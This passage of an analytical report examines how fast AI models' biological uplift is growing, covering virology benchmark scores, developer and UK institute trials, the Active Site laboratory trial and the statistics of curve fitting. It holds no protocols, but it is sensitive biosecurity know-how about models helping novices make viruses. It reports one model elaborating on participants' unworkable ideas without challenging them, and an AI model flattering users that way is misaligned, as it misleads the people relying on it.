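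According to SecureBio's figures, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed the 22.1% average by June 2024, ten months before o3's score made headlines. Judged against that average, the test could no longer provide reassurance, though it could still measure growth. Anthropic nevertheless kept 0.221 as its mark for "notable" performance, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored more than twice that. A forecaster can use the later scores to estimate a slope but should not use them to predict when models will become dangerous, because models have already passed the only natural reference point on the scale.

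### The UK institute's biology tests

The UK AI Security Institute's results are more likely than any developer's to form a consistent series, because it tests models from many companies on its own private questions. Its biology set has over 280 open-ended questions about experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge, on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%. The institute reports that the best models scored about 40% below that baseline in 2022 and about 60% above it in 2025. These are relative differences, so the actual scores were about 23% and 61%, a rise of roughly 13 percentage points a year. This is somewhat slower than the rise on the virology test, which covers a partly different period.

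Reporting a model's score relative to experts obscures the maximum possible score. On troubleshooting questions in biology, experts scored 44% and the best models now do almost 90% better, which puts them at about 83%. A perfect score would be only 127% better than the experts. Models went from level with experts in mid-2024 to 90% better in 2025. Another 90-point gain by the following year would make them 180% better than experts, which would require a score of about 123%.

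The institute's charts also draw a line through the best score so far, which can never fall. If the institute tested ten equally good models, chance would make one look best, and the line would show that luck as progress. The institute usually repeated each task ten times, which keeps this effect small. The effect matters more when a reader estimates a rate from two neighbouring steps.

Other results cover work closer to the laboratory. In late 2024 models first wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, that the institute judged feasible, and staff confirmed some of them by carrying them out. In mid-2025 models first beat experts at answering questions about photographs of laboratory problems. But they still struggled to complete one multi-step DNA design task, even though they had become good at finding the pieces. The dates suggest that knowledge came first, then written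 plans, then advice about images. They don't give a growth rate, because each marks when models reached a different threshold on a different scale.

Two of the institute's findings involve people. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The effect is large and the interval is fairly tight, but the change in success rate depends on how many people succeed unaided. An odds ratio of 4.7 would mean a rise from 5% to about 20%, or from 50% to about 82%. The finding also measures the effect at only one point in time, and for writing rather than laboratory work.

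The institute also says that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But in the Active Site trial, heavier users were not clearly more successful. The institute gave no success rates or control-group result, so its studies can't be used as a data point in a series, though fuller results might make that possible. The institute warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

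### Developers' own uplift trials

Few AI developers publish trials with people, though such trials would be much better evidence than question sets and developers have strong reasons to run them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, credited Anthropic with one human trial and listed none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The list leaves out OpenAI's GPT-4 study, which was eighteen months old by then. Any trend in developers' trials therefore has to be estimated mostly from Anthropic's published results, which include a small laboratory pilot and several exercises on paper.

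| Model | Participants | Task | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2024 version of Claude | 8 people in all | Basic laboratory work | Internet only | No uplift seen; everyone did well |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, up to two days | Internet only | Much higher scores and fewer critical failures than control |
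| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 10 biologists at doctoral level | Written virus protocol, 16 hours over four days | Its own group of 11, internet only | 1.97 times the control score; 5.6 critical failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 10 biologists at doctoral level | Written virus protocol, 16 hours over three days | 6 people, internet only | 6.6 critical failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 12 biologists at doctoral level | Written virus protocol, 16 hours over three days | The same 6 people | 0.64 against 0.37 for control; 4.3 critical failures |
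| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 10 biologists at doctoral level | Written plan for a catastrophic scenario, up to 16 hours | None described | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). They show no uplift in 2024 and a marked advantage in 2025, but the difference could come entirely from a change of task. The 2024 pilot had people work in a laboratory, while the 2025 trial had them write plans. The laboratory tasks were also so easy that the internet-only group succeeded too, so the pilot could not have shown any benefit from a model. Anthropic drew no firm conclusion about uplift from the pilot.

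The participants also changed. For the Opus 4 planning trial, Anthropic recruited contractors through two staffing firms. For the virus protocol trial, it recruited biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or defence. The planning trial is evidence about people without much expertise, while the later trials are evidence about whether a model can help a trained scientist work in an unfamiliar specialty. A growth rate calculated across both kinds of trial would not describe any actual group of people.

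That leaves the virus-protocol trials, which share a task. Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric with 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Comparing the headline scores would suggest that uplift had shrunk. Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as much as their control group, and participants with Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model, scored about 1.7 times as much as theirs (0.64 divided by 0.37).

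The newer model is very unlikely to have been less useful. The ratios were calculated from different control groups, and the later group had only six people. If one of those six had scored 0.30 lower, the control average would have been 0.32 and the ratio would have been 2.0, slightly above the figure for Opus 4.5. With a control average of 0.37, the ratio also couldn't exceed 2.7, even if everyone in the model group wrote a perfect protocol.

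Counting critical failures doesn't require a control group, but it also gives an odd sequence. The count was 5.6 with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The initial rise is more likely due to chance in groups of ten and a difference in schedule than to the newer model making biologists perform worse. The Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which Anthropic warns may account for some of the gap.

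The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is the best comparison in the table. The two groups had the same task, rubric, time limit and control group, which is close to the side-by-side design described earlier. Participants with Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer critical errors on average. However, Anthropic labels the Mythos version, but not Opus 4.6, "h-only", meaning a helpful model without the usual harmlessness training. If Opus 4.6 refused some requests, part of the gain came from Mythos Preview not refusing them.

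A growth rate estimated from two of these models is unreliable because it depends heavily on which two are compared, even when the company, task and rubric are the same. Anthropic had said it would consider the result notable if the average fell below 1.8 critical failures, and Mythos Preview's average was 2.5 above that threshold. At the pace from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, two models about two months apart, a successor would reach the threshold in about two more months. At the pace from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, it would take about nine months, and at the pace from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it would never get there.

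There is still some reason to think the improvement is real. Participants with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group. Experts who had also tested Opus 4.6 noticed better tool use, and two of them raised their feasibility ratings for the same scenario. But the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same number as the best one written with Opus 4.6, and no participant produced a complete protocol. The average result improved but the best did not, and because the risk may depend on the few most capable people, it isn't obvious which a forecaster should use.

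The catastrophic-scenario trial suggests no growth, since graders judged its overall results consistent with earlier generations of model. They also noted that Mythos Preview sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea when it should have challenged it. Participants had to produce something more open-ended than a published protocol, so both findings may be correct. Models could be getting better at assembling known methods without getting much better at judging new ones.

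It is also becoming less clear that the measurement should include a person. Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virus protocol alone five times, with extra tools, and those attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for biologists working with the model. Five attempts are too few to show that the biologists added nothing. If they did add nothing, though, trials on paper will increasingly measure the model alone, and only laboratory trials will show the human part of uplift.

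Later announcements add no comparable numbers to the table. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic said that the version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That judgement is about a different group of people and includes no number to compare with 5.6, 6.6 and 4.3.

### Borrowing a slope from general measures

Biology lacks a good series of measurements, so some forecasters take a growth rate from measures of general AI ability, which have more data. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so forecasters can compare a new model with an old one even after the old one's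 tests have saturated.

The argument for borrowing a growth rate from another field is that the same general-purpose models are used in both. A model that reasons better about code probably also reasons better about a failed experiment, and the UK institute found progress in every field it tested. The growth is evidently not limited to one kind of software task. The institute applied METR's method to its own hacking tasks and estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete doubled about every eight months, or faster. It also cites METR's finding that this length has grown in mathematics, competitive programming and the visual use of computers.

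The work in all of those fields is on a computer, however, where a model can try something, see an error within seconds and try again. In a laboratory, a person does the work, cells take days to grow, and a mistake may show up only at the end. The number of hours a task takes an expert is also a poorer guide to its difficulty in a laboratory, because a procedure can take a week that is mostly waiting, while the hard part lasts ten minutes. Nobody has shown that a horizon measured in hours means the same thing for laboratory work as for computer work.

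Even if the general rate did carry over, a forecaster couldn't tell from a doubling time for software tasks which measure of uplift should double. The Active Site trial's pooled estimate for a typical task is a risk ratio of about 1.4. Suppose "ability" doubles three times in two years. If the risk ratio doubles each time, it reaches about 11. If only the excess over 1 doubles, it grows from 0.4 to 3.2, and the ratio reaches 4.2. If there were no uplift to begin with, the first method would still turn a ratio of 1 into 8, while the second would leave it at 1 no matter how many times ability doubled.

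The general rates are not stable either. In May 2026, the UK institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about four months, using 80% success instead of 50%. Over two years, an eight-month doubling time gives an eightfold increase, while a four-month doubling time gives a 64-fold increase. General measures also have upper limits. METR said in the same month that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

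To justify borrowing a growth rate from a general measure, a forecaster would need results for several models of different ages, each with a general score and an uplift measured in the same laboratory trial. The forecaster could then estimate how much uplift tends to come with a given rise in the general score, and check the relationship on a model left out of the estimate. At present, dozens of models have general scores, but the large laboratory trial covers only one generation of models. Its participants could also switch freely between several companies' products, so the trial doesn't show which model's score should be paired with its result.

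The general measures are good evidence that newer models are substantially more capable than those of mid-2025, and therefore that the Active Site result is out of date as a description of current models. They show which way uplift is likely to change, but not how fast.

### A second laboratory trial

Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that Active Site had planned a follow-up, due later that year. Active Site does not appear to have published a result by early October, and no other group seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. Repeats are rare partly because they are expensive. According to METR, the first trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year.

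The closest thing to a second data point is the transcript comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues, in which 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models. The 2026 models also handled poorly worded questions much better, which matters because beginners often don't know what to ask. The task was the same for all the models, so the study compares their advice fairly, but it doesn't measure uplift.

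A proper repeat would keep the tasks, the recruitment rules, the internet-only control group and the scoring targets, but let participants use the best models of 2026. It would provide a true second data point for novices in a laboratory, which does not yet exist. The resulting growth rate would probably still be imprecise, because both measurements are uncertain.

In the first trial, Hong and colleagues reported a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio for completing the core tasks. This implies a standard error of about 0.61 on a logarithmic scale. If a second trial were equally precise, the standard error of the change between them would be 0.61 × √2, or about 0.86. Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 5.4. The risk ratio would therefore have to grow more than fivefold between the trials for the growth to be statistically significant at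 the conventional 5% level.

A larger second trial would have limited benefit because it would not reduce the uncertainty in the first. Even if it measured the new risk ratio perfectly, growth of less than about 3.3 times would still be hard to distinguish from none. Researchers could detect smaller growth by comparing the pooled estimates, which use partial progress as well as complete successes. The first trial's pooled range for a typical task was 0.74 to 2.62, so by the same calculation the smallest detectable growth is about 2.4 times for two equally precise trials and about 1.9 times if the second is perfect. A repeat could therefore detect a doubling only under nearly ideal conditions, though it could certainly detect the arrival of models that let a large share of novices finish.

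Adding a third group to the follow-up, using the mid-2025 models, would remove the dependence on the first trial's few successes. Novices using the old and new models would attempt the same tasks in the same months, with the same internet available. However, somebody would have to keep the old models available, and 75 more novices would increase the number of participants by perhaps half, in a trial that was already too small to detect a doubling in one generation of models.

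## How the choice of curve changes the projection

Even a well-run repeat of the Active Site trial would give a forecaster only two data points, too few to show which curve to extend. Curves that give the same projection for next year can differ by a factor of two by the third year, so a forecaster needs a way to check the chosen curve against results that weren't used to choose it.

### Four shapes of growth

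In these formulas, p is the success rate after t years and p₀ is the success rate today. The forecaster has to estimate or assume the other constants.

| Shape | Formula | What happens each year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | p = p₀ + a × t | The success rate rises by the same number of points |
| Exponential | p = p₀ × gᵗ | The success rate multiplies by g |
| Logistic | p ÷ (1 − p) = gᵗ × p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀) | The odds multiply by g |
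| Sudden step | p = p₀ before date T, p₁ after it | Nothing, until one large jump |

A success rate projected along a rising straight line or exponential curve will eventually pass 100%. A logistic curve avoids this because it sets the success rate to odds ÷ (1 + odds), which gets closer to 100% as the odds grow but never reaches it. For example, odds of 3 give a success rate of 75%, and odds of 99 give 99%.

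If the odds of success are multiplied by g each year, the success rate p follows an S-shaped curve with a slope of ln(g) × p × (1 − p). When the odds double every year, the success rate rises at about 6 percentage points a year when it is at 10%, about 17 at 50%, and about 6 again at 90%. The early part of the curve looks exponential because odds and probabilities are almost equal when success is rare. Doubling the odds twice raises a 1% success rate to 3.9%, while doubling the rate itself twice raises it to 4%, a difference too small for any realistic trial to detect.

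Odds also treat successes and failures alike. A rise from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the odds of success, and so does a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the failure rate. Ratios of percentages can mislead because the same ratio can correspond to different changes in odds. A fourfold rise, like the one Justen found on the text-only virology questions, multiplies the odds by about 5 if it is from 5% to 20%, but by 16 if it is from 20% to 80%.

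Statisticians who study test results have another reason to work in odds. In their standard models, the logarithm of the odds that a person solves a problem depends on their ability minus the problem's difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the odds multiply by the same factor every year. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied a model of this kind to METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty is nearly flat across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

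Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding means that the horizon can double steadily without the odds of success on any particular task growing steadily. Constant growth in odds is therefore also an assumption, though a more sensible default than constant growth in percentages.

### The virology benchmark in odds

Three scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, two reported by TIME and the last from the May 2026 press report, seem to show the odds doubling about once a year.

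| Date | Score | Odds | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 26.9% | 0.37 | |
| April 2025 | 43.8% | 0.78 | 2.1 times in 10 months |
| May 2026 | 61% | 1.56 | 2.0 times in 13 months |

One more doubling would bring the odds to about 3.1 and the score to about 76%. The next table shows projections from different curves, treating the rise from 43.8% to 61% as one year's growth. The last row assumes that models can never score above 80%, perhaps because some questions have faulty answer keys. If the score p has a ceiling L, then p ÷ (L − p) grows by a constant factor.

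| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78% | 95% | 113% |
| Exponential | 85% | 118% | 165% |
| Logistic | 76% | 86% | 93% |
| Logistic with an 80% ceiling | 72% | 77% | 79% |

The straight line and the logistic curve give almost the same one-year projection from a score near 50%, because the middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight. By the third year, the straight line projects an impossible score, and the logistic projection shifts by 14 points depending on the assumed ceiling.

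These are three selected points, though, and the 61% is particularly doubtful. It matches the score for the text questions alone in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025). If the figure came from there, the second doubling took seven months instead of thirteen, and part of the increase came from dropping the questions with pictures.

### Holding back the latest scores

The simplest test of a projection is to hide the most recent results, fit the curve to the older ones, and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. To avoid bias, the forecaster should choose the curve, the starting date and the source of the later scores before seeing those scores. It also helps to include a forecast of no change, since a method that can't predict better than that is of little use.

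A projection made in April 2025 could have used scores of 26.9% from June 2024, 33.6% from October 2024 and 43.8% from April 2025. In log-odds, these three points lie almost exactly on a straight line, with the odds multiplying by about 2.5 each year. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the full set of questions, including those with pictures. It scored 52.0%, the highest SecureBio had recorded. Anthropic reported 57.4% for Mythos Preview the same month.

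| Method | Projection for April 2026 | Error against SecureBio's 52.0% | Error against Anthropic's 57.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44% | −8 points | −14 points |
| Odds double in a year | 61% | +9 points | +4 points |
| Linear | 64% | +12 points | +7 points |
| Logistic | 66% | +14 points | +8 points |
| Exponential | 79% | +27 points | +21 points |

The exponential curve was far off on either score. The linear and logistic curves overshot by similar amounts, so the main error was in the slope, and a better shape would not have fixed it. Against SecureBio's own score, assuming no change would have been more accurate than every curve in the table. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the overshoot, because SecureBio averaged at least ten runs and put the uncertainty at 0.3 points.

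A yearly doubling looks reasonable in this table, particularly against Anthropic's figure, but it has an unfair advantage because the doubling rule came from data that included a 2026 score. Someone using only the 2025 data would have chosen 2.5.

Scores from later in 2026 don't settle whether the odds kept doubling each year after o3. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's next flagship scored about 54% in June without the Codex harness, the software OpenAI wraps around its models for longer tasks. On SecureBio's results, growth in the odds slowed from about 2.5 times a year before o3 to about 1.4 times a year after it. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives 67.4% for a model released in August, close to the 66% that a yearly doubling from o3 would have predicted. The doubling therefore holds if a forecaster compares SecureBio's score for o3 with xAI's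 score for Grok 4.6, but not if the forecaster uses only SecureBio's scores. Using one tester throughout is better practice, although SecureBio's published scores may not include the strongest model available at the time.

Refitting the same data with another curve shows how much of a projection comes from the data and how much from the curve's shape. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, where METR had used an exponential one. They estimated that growth had passed its fastest point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. Their curve is at half its ceiling when growth is fastest, so horizons would never exceed about twice their fitted level of June 2025.

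The S-shaped curve matched the 15 points more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's curve. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the two curves were fitted on different scales. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% miss the same weight at any length. Ge and colleagues fitted and scored theirs on the horizon itself, where the few longest values dominate the total error. They say that the two fits are not directly comparable, and they present their curve as a sign that exponential forecasts are fragile rather than as their own forecast. Both curves were also scored on the same points used to fit them.

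Later data points can settle which curve is right when refitting the earlier ones can't. METR kept adding models until May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian describe the longer series as exponential. That is evidence against a plateau beginning in mid-2025, but only weak evidence about one beginning in 2027.

### How far ahead researchers have predicted abilities

Researchers usually predict model scores from the amount of computation used in training, which tracks ability more closely than calendar time does. Two recent studies left some results out when fitting their curves, then reported how accurately the curves predicted them.

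In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted openly available models into four periods ending in March 2025. For each period, they fitted a logistic curve that 98% of models should score below at a given level of computation. They then checked the curve against the next period's models, about three months of releases. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On competition mathematics, newer models scored above the curve more often than the intended 2%.

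Three months is a short test for a three-year projection. The check also covered only levels of computation that earlier models had already reached, so it showed that the curve mostly stayed in place, but not that it could be extended to larger models. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the logistic curve's coverage was off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation.

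In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) extended curves fitted on smaller models to a larger one. They used Pythia, a family of small models with well-documented training, and tried to predict how often the largest would solve school mathematics problems. They fitted the curves only to models trained with less computation than the largest, adding models with more computation step by step. Predictions became useful once the fit included a model trained with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's computation. With only models below that threshold, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

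Even the useful predictions had a relative error of about 10% on the logarithm of the pass rate, so for a true pass rate of 5%, the prediction would be between 3.7% and 6.7%. That is good enough for many purposes, and far better than anyone can do for laboratory uplift. But the models came from one family and were trained in the same way, and the tasks were ones a computer can mark.

The number of attempts also mattered. With one attempt or a hundred per problem, Schaeffer and colleagues could project the target model's performance from a model with about a hundredth of its computation. When they counted a problem as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, they needed a model with at least about a thirtieth. A projection for someone who gets one try can therefore differ in level and reliability from one for someone who can keep trying.

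### When a smooth curve fails

A ceiling can stop growth well before 100%. Zhang and colleagues found that on some benchmarks the best scores soon reached a limit set by the size of the model, while in mathematics the limit kept rising. A ceiling is hard to detect in early data, because curves with different ceilings look alike until growth slows. In a laboratory, a ceiling could come from anything that advice can't fix, such as poor manual technique or a shortage of time.

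Scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a person must get all ten right. If the success rate on each step rises from 70% to 80% to 90%, the success rate on the whole task rises from 3% to 11% to 35%. Moving from 70% to 80% raises the odds on each step by a factor of only 1.7 but roughly quadruples the odds on the whole task. Someone who recorded only finished tasks would see almost nothing for years and then a rapid rise, which records of the individual steps would have let them anticipate.

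The partial results in the Active Site trial are useful for projection because they can show progress that the number of completions misses. Hong and colleagues point out that some procedures had initial barriers, such as working out an approach and identifying the right materials, that kept people from beginning any meaningful work. A better model could help many people past such a barrier without changing the number who finish. A later model could then produce a large jump in completions.

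Some abilities appear abruptly inside the model, however they are scored. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked small Pythia models as they learned to copy repeated sequences. The ability went from almost nothing to nearly complete between one saved stage of training and the next. Before that jump, an internal signal that the ability depends on had already risen to about ten times its baseline, and in four of five sets of models it gave earlier warning than the usual measure of training progress. This is encouraging, but the ability was simple and researchers already knew its precursor. Nobody has identified a comparable internal signal for the ability to help a novice in a laboratory.

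New training methods can change the slope for everyone at once. Ge and colleagues suggest that METR's steady exponential is a chain of S-curves, with early gains from larger models and later ones from training models to reason step by step. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one flattens. If so, a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that new methods will keep arriving on time. That assumption has held so far, but past scores contain no information about the next method.

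Changes in tools or model versions can produce a false jump in scores. In SecureBio's pre-release report, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on a separate test of rare biological knowledge. In its later report, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on that test, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score near 59% for GPT-5.5. The difference of about six points between the two GPT-5.5 scores may reflect changes between the pre-release and released versions, or in how SecureBio ran them. It is large enough to distort a growth rate estimated from two successive models.

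### A three-year illustration for laboratory work

A forecaster can apply the same arithmetic to laboratory success, but only as an illustration, because nobody has measured how fast it is growing. Whether laboratory success follows benchmark scores is a separate question.

Multiplying the Active Site control group's 6.6% success rate by the pooled risk ratio of 1.32 gives a starting success rate of 8.7% for novices with mid-2025 models, or odds of about 0.095. If the odds double every year, the success rate reaches 16% after one year, 28% after two and 43% after three, in mid-2028. These figures apply to similar novices in the same well-stocked laboratory.

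Other curves that give nearly the same rate after one year soon diverge. Adding 8.7 percentage points each year gives success rates of 17%, 26% and 35% after one, two and three years. Doubling the success rate itself each year gives 17%, 35% and 70%, and would pass 100% in the fourth year. If half of all novices would fail regardless of advice, a logistic curve with a 50% ceiling lowers the three-year figure from 43% to 31%. If the rate rises in a sudden step, it could stay at 9% for the whole period or jump next month.

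The starting success rate is also uncertain, since the risk ratio's credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 puts it between 4.6% and 15.5%. If the odds still double every year, the success rate after three years is between 28% and 59%. That range leaves out the uncertainty in the control group's rate. Keeping the ratio at 1.32 and varying the control rate over its 95% interval, roughly 3% to 14%, gives a three-year rate of about 24% to 65%.

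Now keep the starting point at 8.7% and change the yearly growth in the odds.

| Yearly growth in odds | Success after 1 year | Success after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 9% | 9% |
| 1.4 | 12% | 21% |
| 2 | 16% | 43% |
| 2.5 | 19% | 60% |
| 4 | 28% | 86% |

After one year, the range from the slope is 9% to 28%, almost identical to the 9% to 27% from the risk ratio. After three years, the range from the slope is 9% to 86%, more than twice as wide as the range from the risk ratio. In log-odds, an error in the starting point stays the same size throughout the projection, while an error in the slope is added again every year.

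This comparison depends on the range of slopes allowed. The range from 1 to 4 is a judgement, whereas the interval on the risk ratio comes from data. If the odds were known to grow between 1.7 and 2.3 times a year, the three-year range would be 32% to 54%, and the starting point would matter more. But no laboratory evidence supports so narrow a range. Even SecureBio's scores on a single benchmark gave slopes of 2.5 in one period and 1.4 in the next, which lead to three-year figures of 60% and 21%. For a projection of two or three years, the unmeasured slope therefore matters more than the uncertain starting point. Repeating the 2025 trial with thousands of people and the same models would not narrow the 9% to 86% range, because that range comes from the slope.

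## Whether test scores predict success in the laboratory

The three-year illustration assumed that novices' odds of laboratory success double each year, roughly as the odds on the virology benchmark had. That assumption needs evidence that gains on a test carry over to laboratory work. Two studies published in February 2026 allow a rough check, because both gave novices AI models from about mid-2025. Novices in one study worked at computers, and those in the other, the Active Site trial, worked in a laboratory.

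### A large gain on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, and came from eight benchmarks. They ranged from multiple-choice questions to a virology problem with a 13-hour limit.

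Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, which reduced the effect of differences in ability. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, took the coding tasks, typically one each, either with models or without.

The paper's abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the main text labels that interval as one for an odds ratio. The accuracy figures fit the main text's label. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, and multiplying the odds at 5% by 4.16 gives odds that correspond to an accuracy of about 18%. It is therefore better to describe novices with models as about 3.4 times as accurate. This is still a large effect, although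 they got more than four in five answers wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. On a similar test about working with human pathogens, the novices scored 41% with models and 10% without, and experts scored 31%. The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. This difference in time doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups of novices.

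Models working alone often did even better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research skills, the scores were 61% and 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test on which the best model alone scored 21% and novices using models scored 28%. This is weak evidence that people improve on a model's answers, because the researchers stopped collecting responses early after a few participants found the questions posted online.

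Models gave no measurable benefit on the long virology problem, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. They also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, so this result deserves less weight than the others. Still, it suggests that uplift depends on what other materials people have.

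The study's written results come from only ten people, which is its main weakness as a guide to the wider population. Participants also knew when they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a rise from 5% to 17%. A more important limit for a projection is that participants didn't have to make anything work in a laboratory.

### The same generation of models at the bench

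For a simple comparison of the two studies, the table applies the odds ratio of 4.16 to the Active Site trial's control group, as if the ratio had carried over unchanged.

| Task | Without models | Expected with models at an odds ratio of 4.16 | Observed with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55% | 84% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 48% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 36% | 18% |
| All three | 6.6% | 23% | 5.2% |

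Every observed figure is lower than the expected one, but the trial was small, and its confidence intervals exclude the expected figure only for DNA assembly and the full sequence. If the true odds ratio on computer tasks were 2.63, the lower bound of its confidence interval, the expected figure for the full sequence would be 16%, which is within the trial's confidence interval. The observed figure for DNA assembly would still be clearly below the expected one.

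The pooled estimate from the Active Site trial, which combines whole-task results for all five tasks, gives a rough measure of how much of the gain on computer tasks carried over to the laboratory. Applying its risk ratio of 1.32 to the 6.6% success rate for the full sequence gives 8.7%, an odds ratio of about 1.35. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the gain on computer tasks. Based on the credible interval for the risk ratio, this share could be anywhere from below zero to about two-thirds.

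If the same share of future gains carried over to the laboratory, a yearly doubling of the odds of success on a benchmark would raise the laboratory success rate from 8.7% to about 13% in three years. The rate would reach about 28% if two-thirds of the gains carried over, and about 43% if all of them did. The share was estimated by comparing people with and without models, so it may not apply to improvements between models. The calculation also assumes that the share stays constant, which depends on why so little of the gain carried over in 2025.

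### Why the gain was smaller in the laboratory

The most familiar explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't get fully from text. If this were the main obstacle, models should have helped least with manual work and most with decisions that people can make at a computer. The Active Site results look more like the reverse. The evidence of benefit was strongest for keeping cells alive, which takes careful, repeated handwork. The model group did slightly worse than the control group at DNA assembly, which starts with comparing sequences on a screen and choosing materials.

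Hong and colleagues found the same contrast in the chat logs. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Participants with model access requested materials sooner than the control group but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices made a virus. Nine people completed the full sequence within eight weeks without a teacher, and five of them had no model. Lack of practice evidently didn't make the work impossible, but it probably made it much harder, since almost a third of the model group never succeeded at cell culture despite unlimited attempts. Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense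 if they needed to watch experienced scientists work.

Novices may also have failed because they could not tell good answers from bad ones. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The computer study measured this directly by asking participants how confident they were. When novices with models said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% on average. Controls scored about 35% at the same stated confidence, so models improved people's judgement of their own answers but left it poor. Most novices with models (83%) had tried to check what the models told them, so carelessness isn't the obvious reason.

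Experts also need to catch errors, but they are better able to. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which draws on a feature in *Nature*, describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in biochemistry at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, used a Google system that generates research hypotheses. The system misinterpreted her question, and she and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting it before it began. A novice would probably have let it run uncorrected, and all 108 strategies it produced would then have addressed a problem that didn't exist.

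Participants may also have used the models badly. This was clearly part of the problem on computer tasks, since models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Refusals don't explain much of that gap, because about 90% of participants gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Novices who deferred more to the models also tended to do better.

The evidence from the laboratory is less clear. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most were not ignoring the models. Neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture, although the estimates are imprecise. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The model users' doubts may have been partly justified, because trusting a model more helps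 only when its advice is better than the user's own judgement. The models' advice was better on most of the written tests, but often not when participants were choosing materials for DNA assembly.

### What the transcripts and notebooks showed

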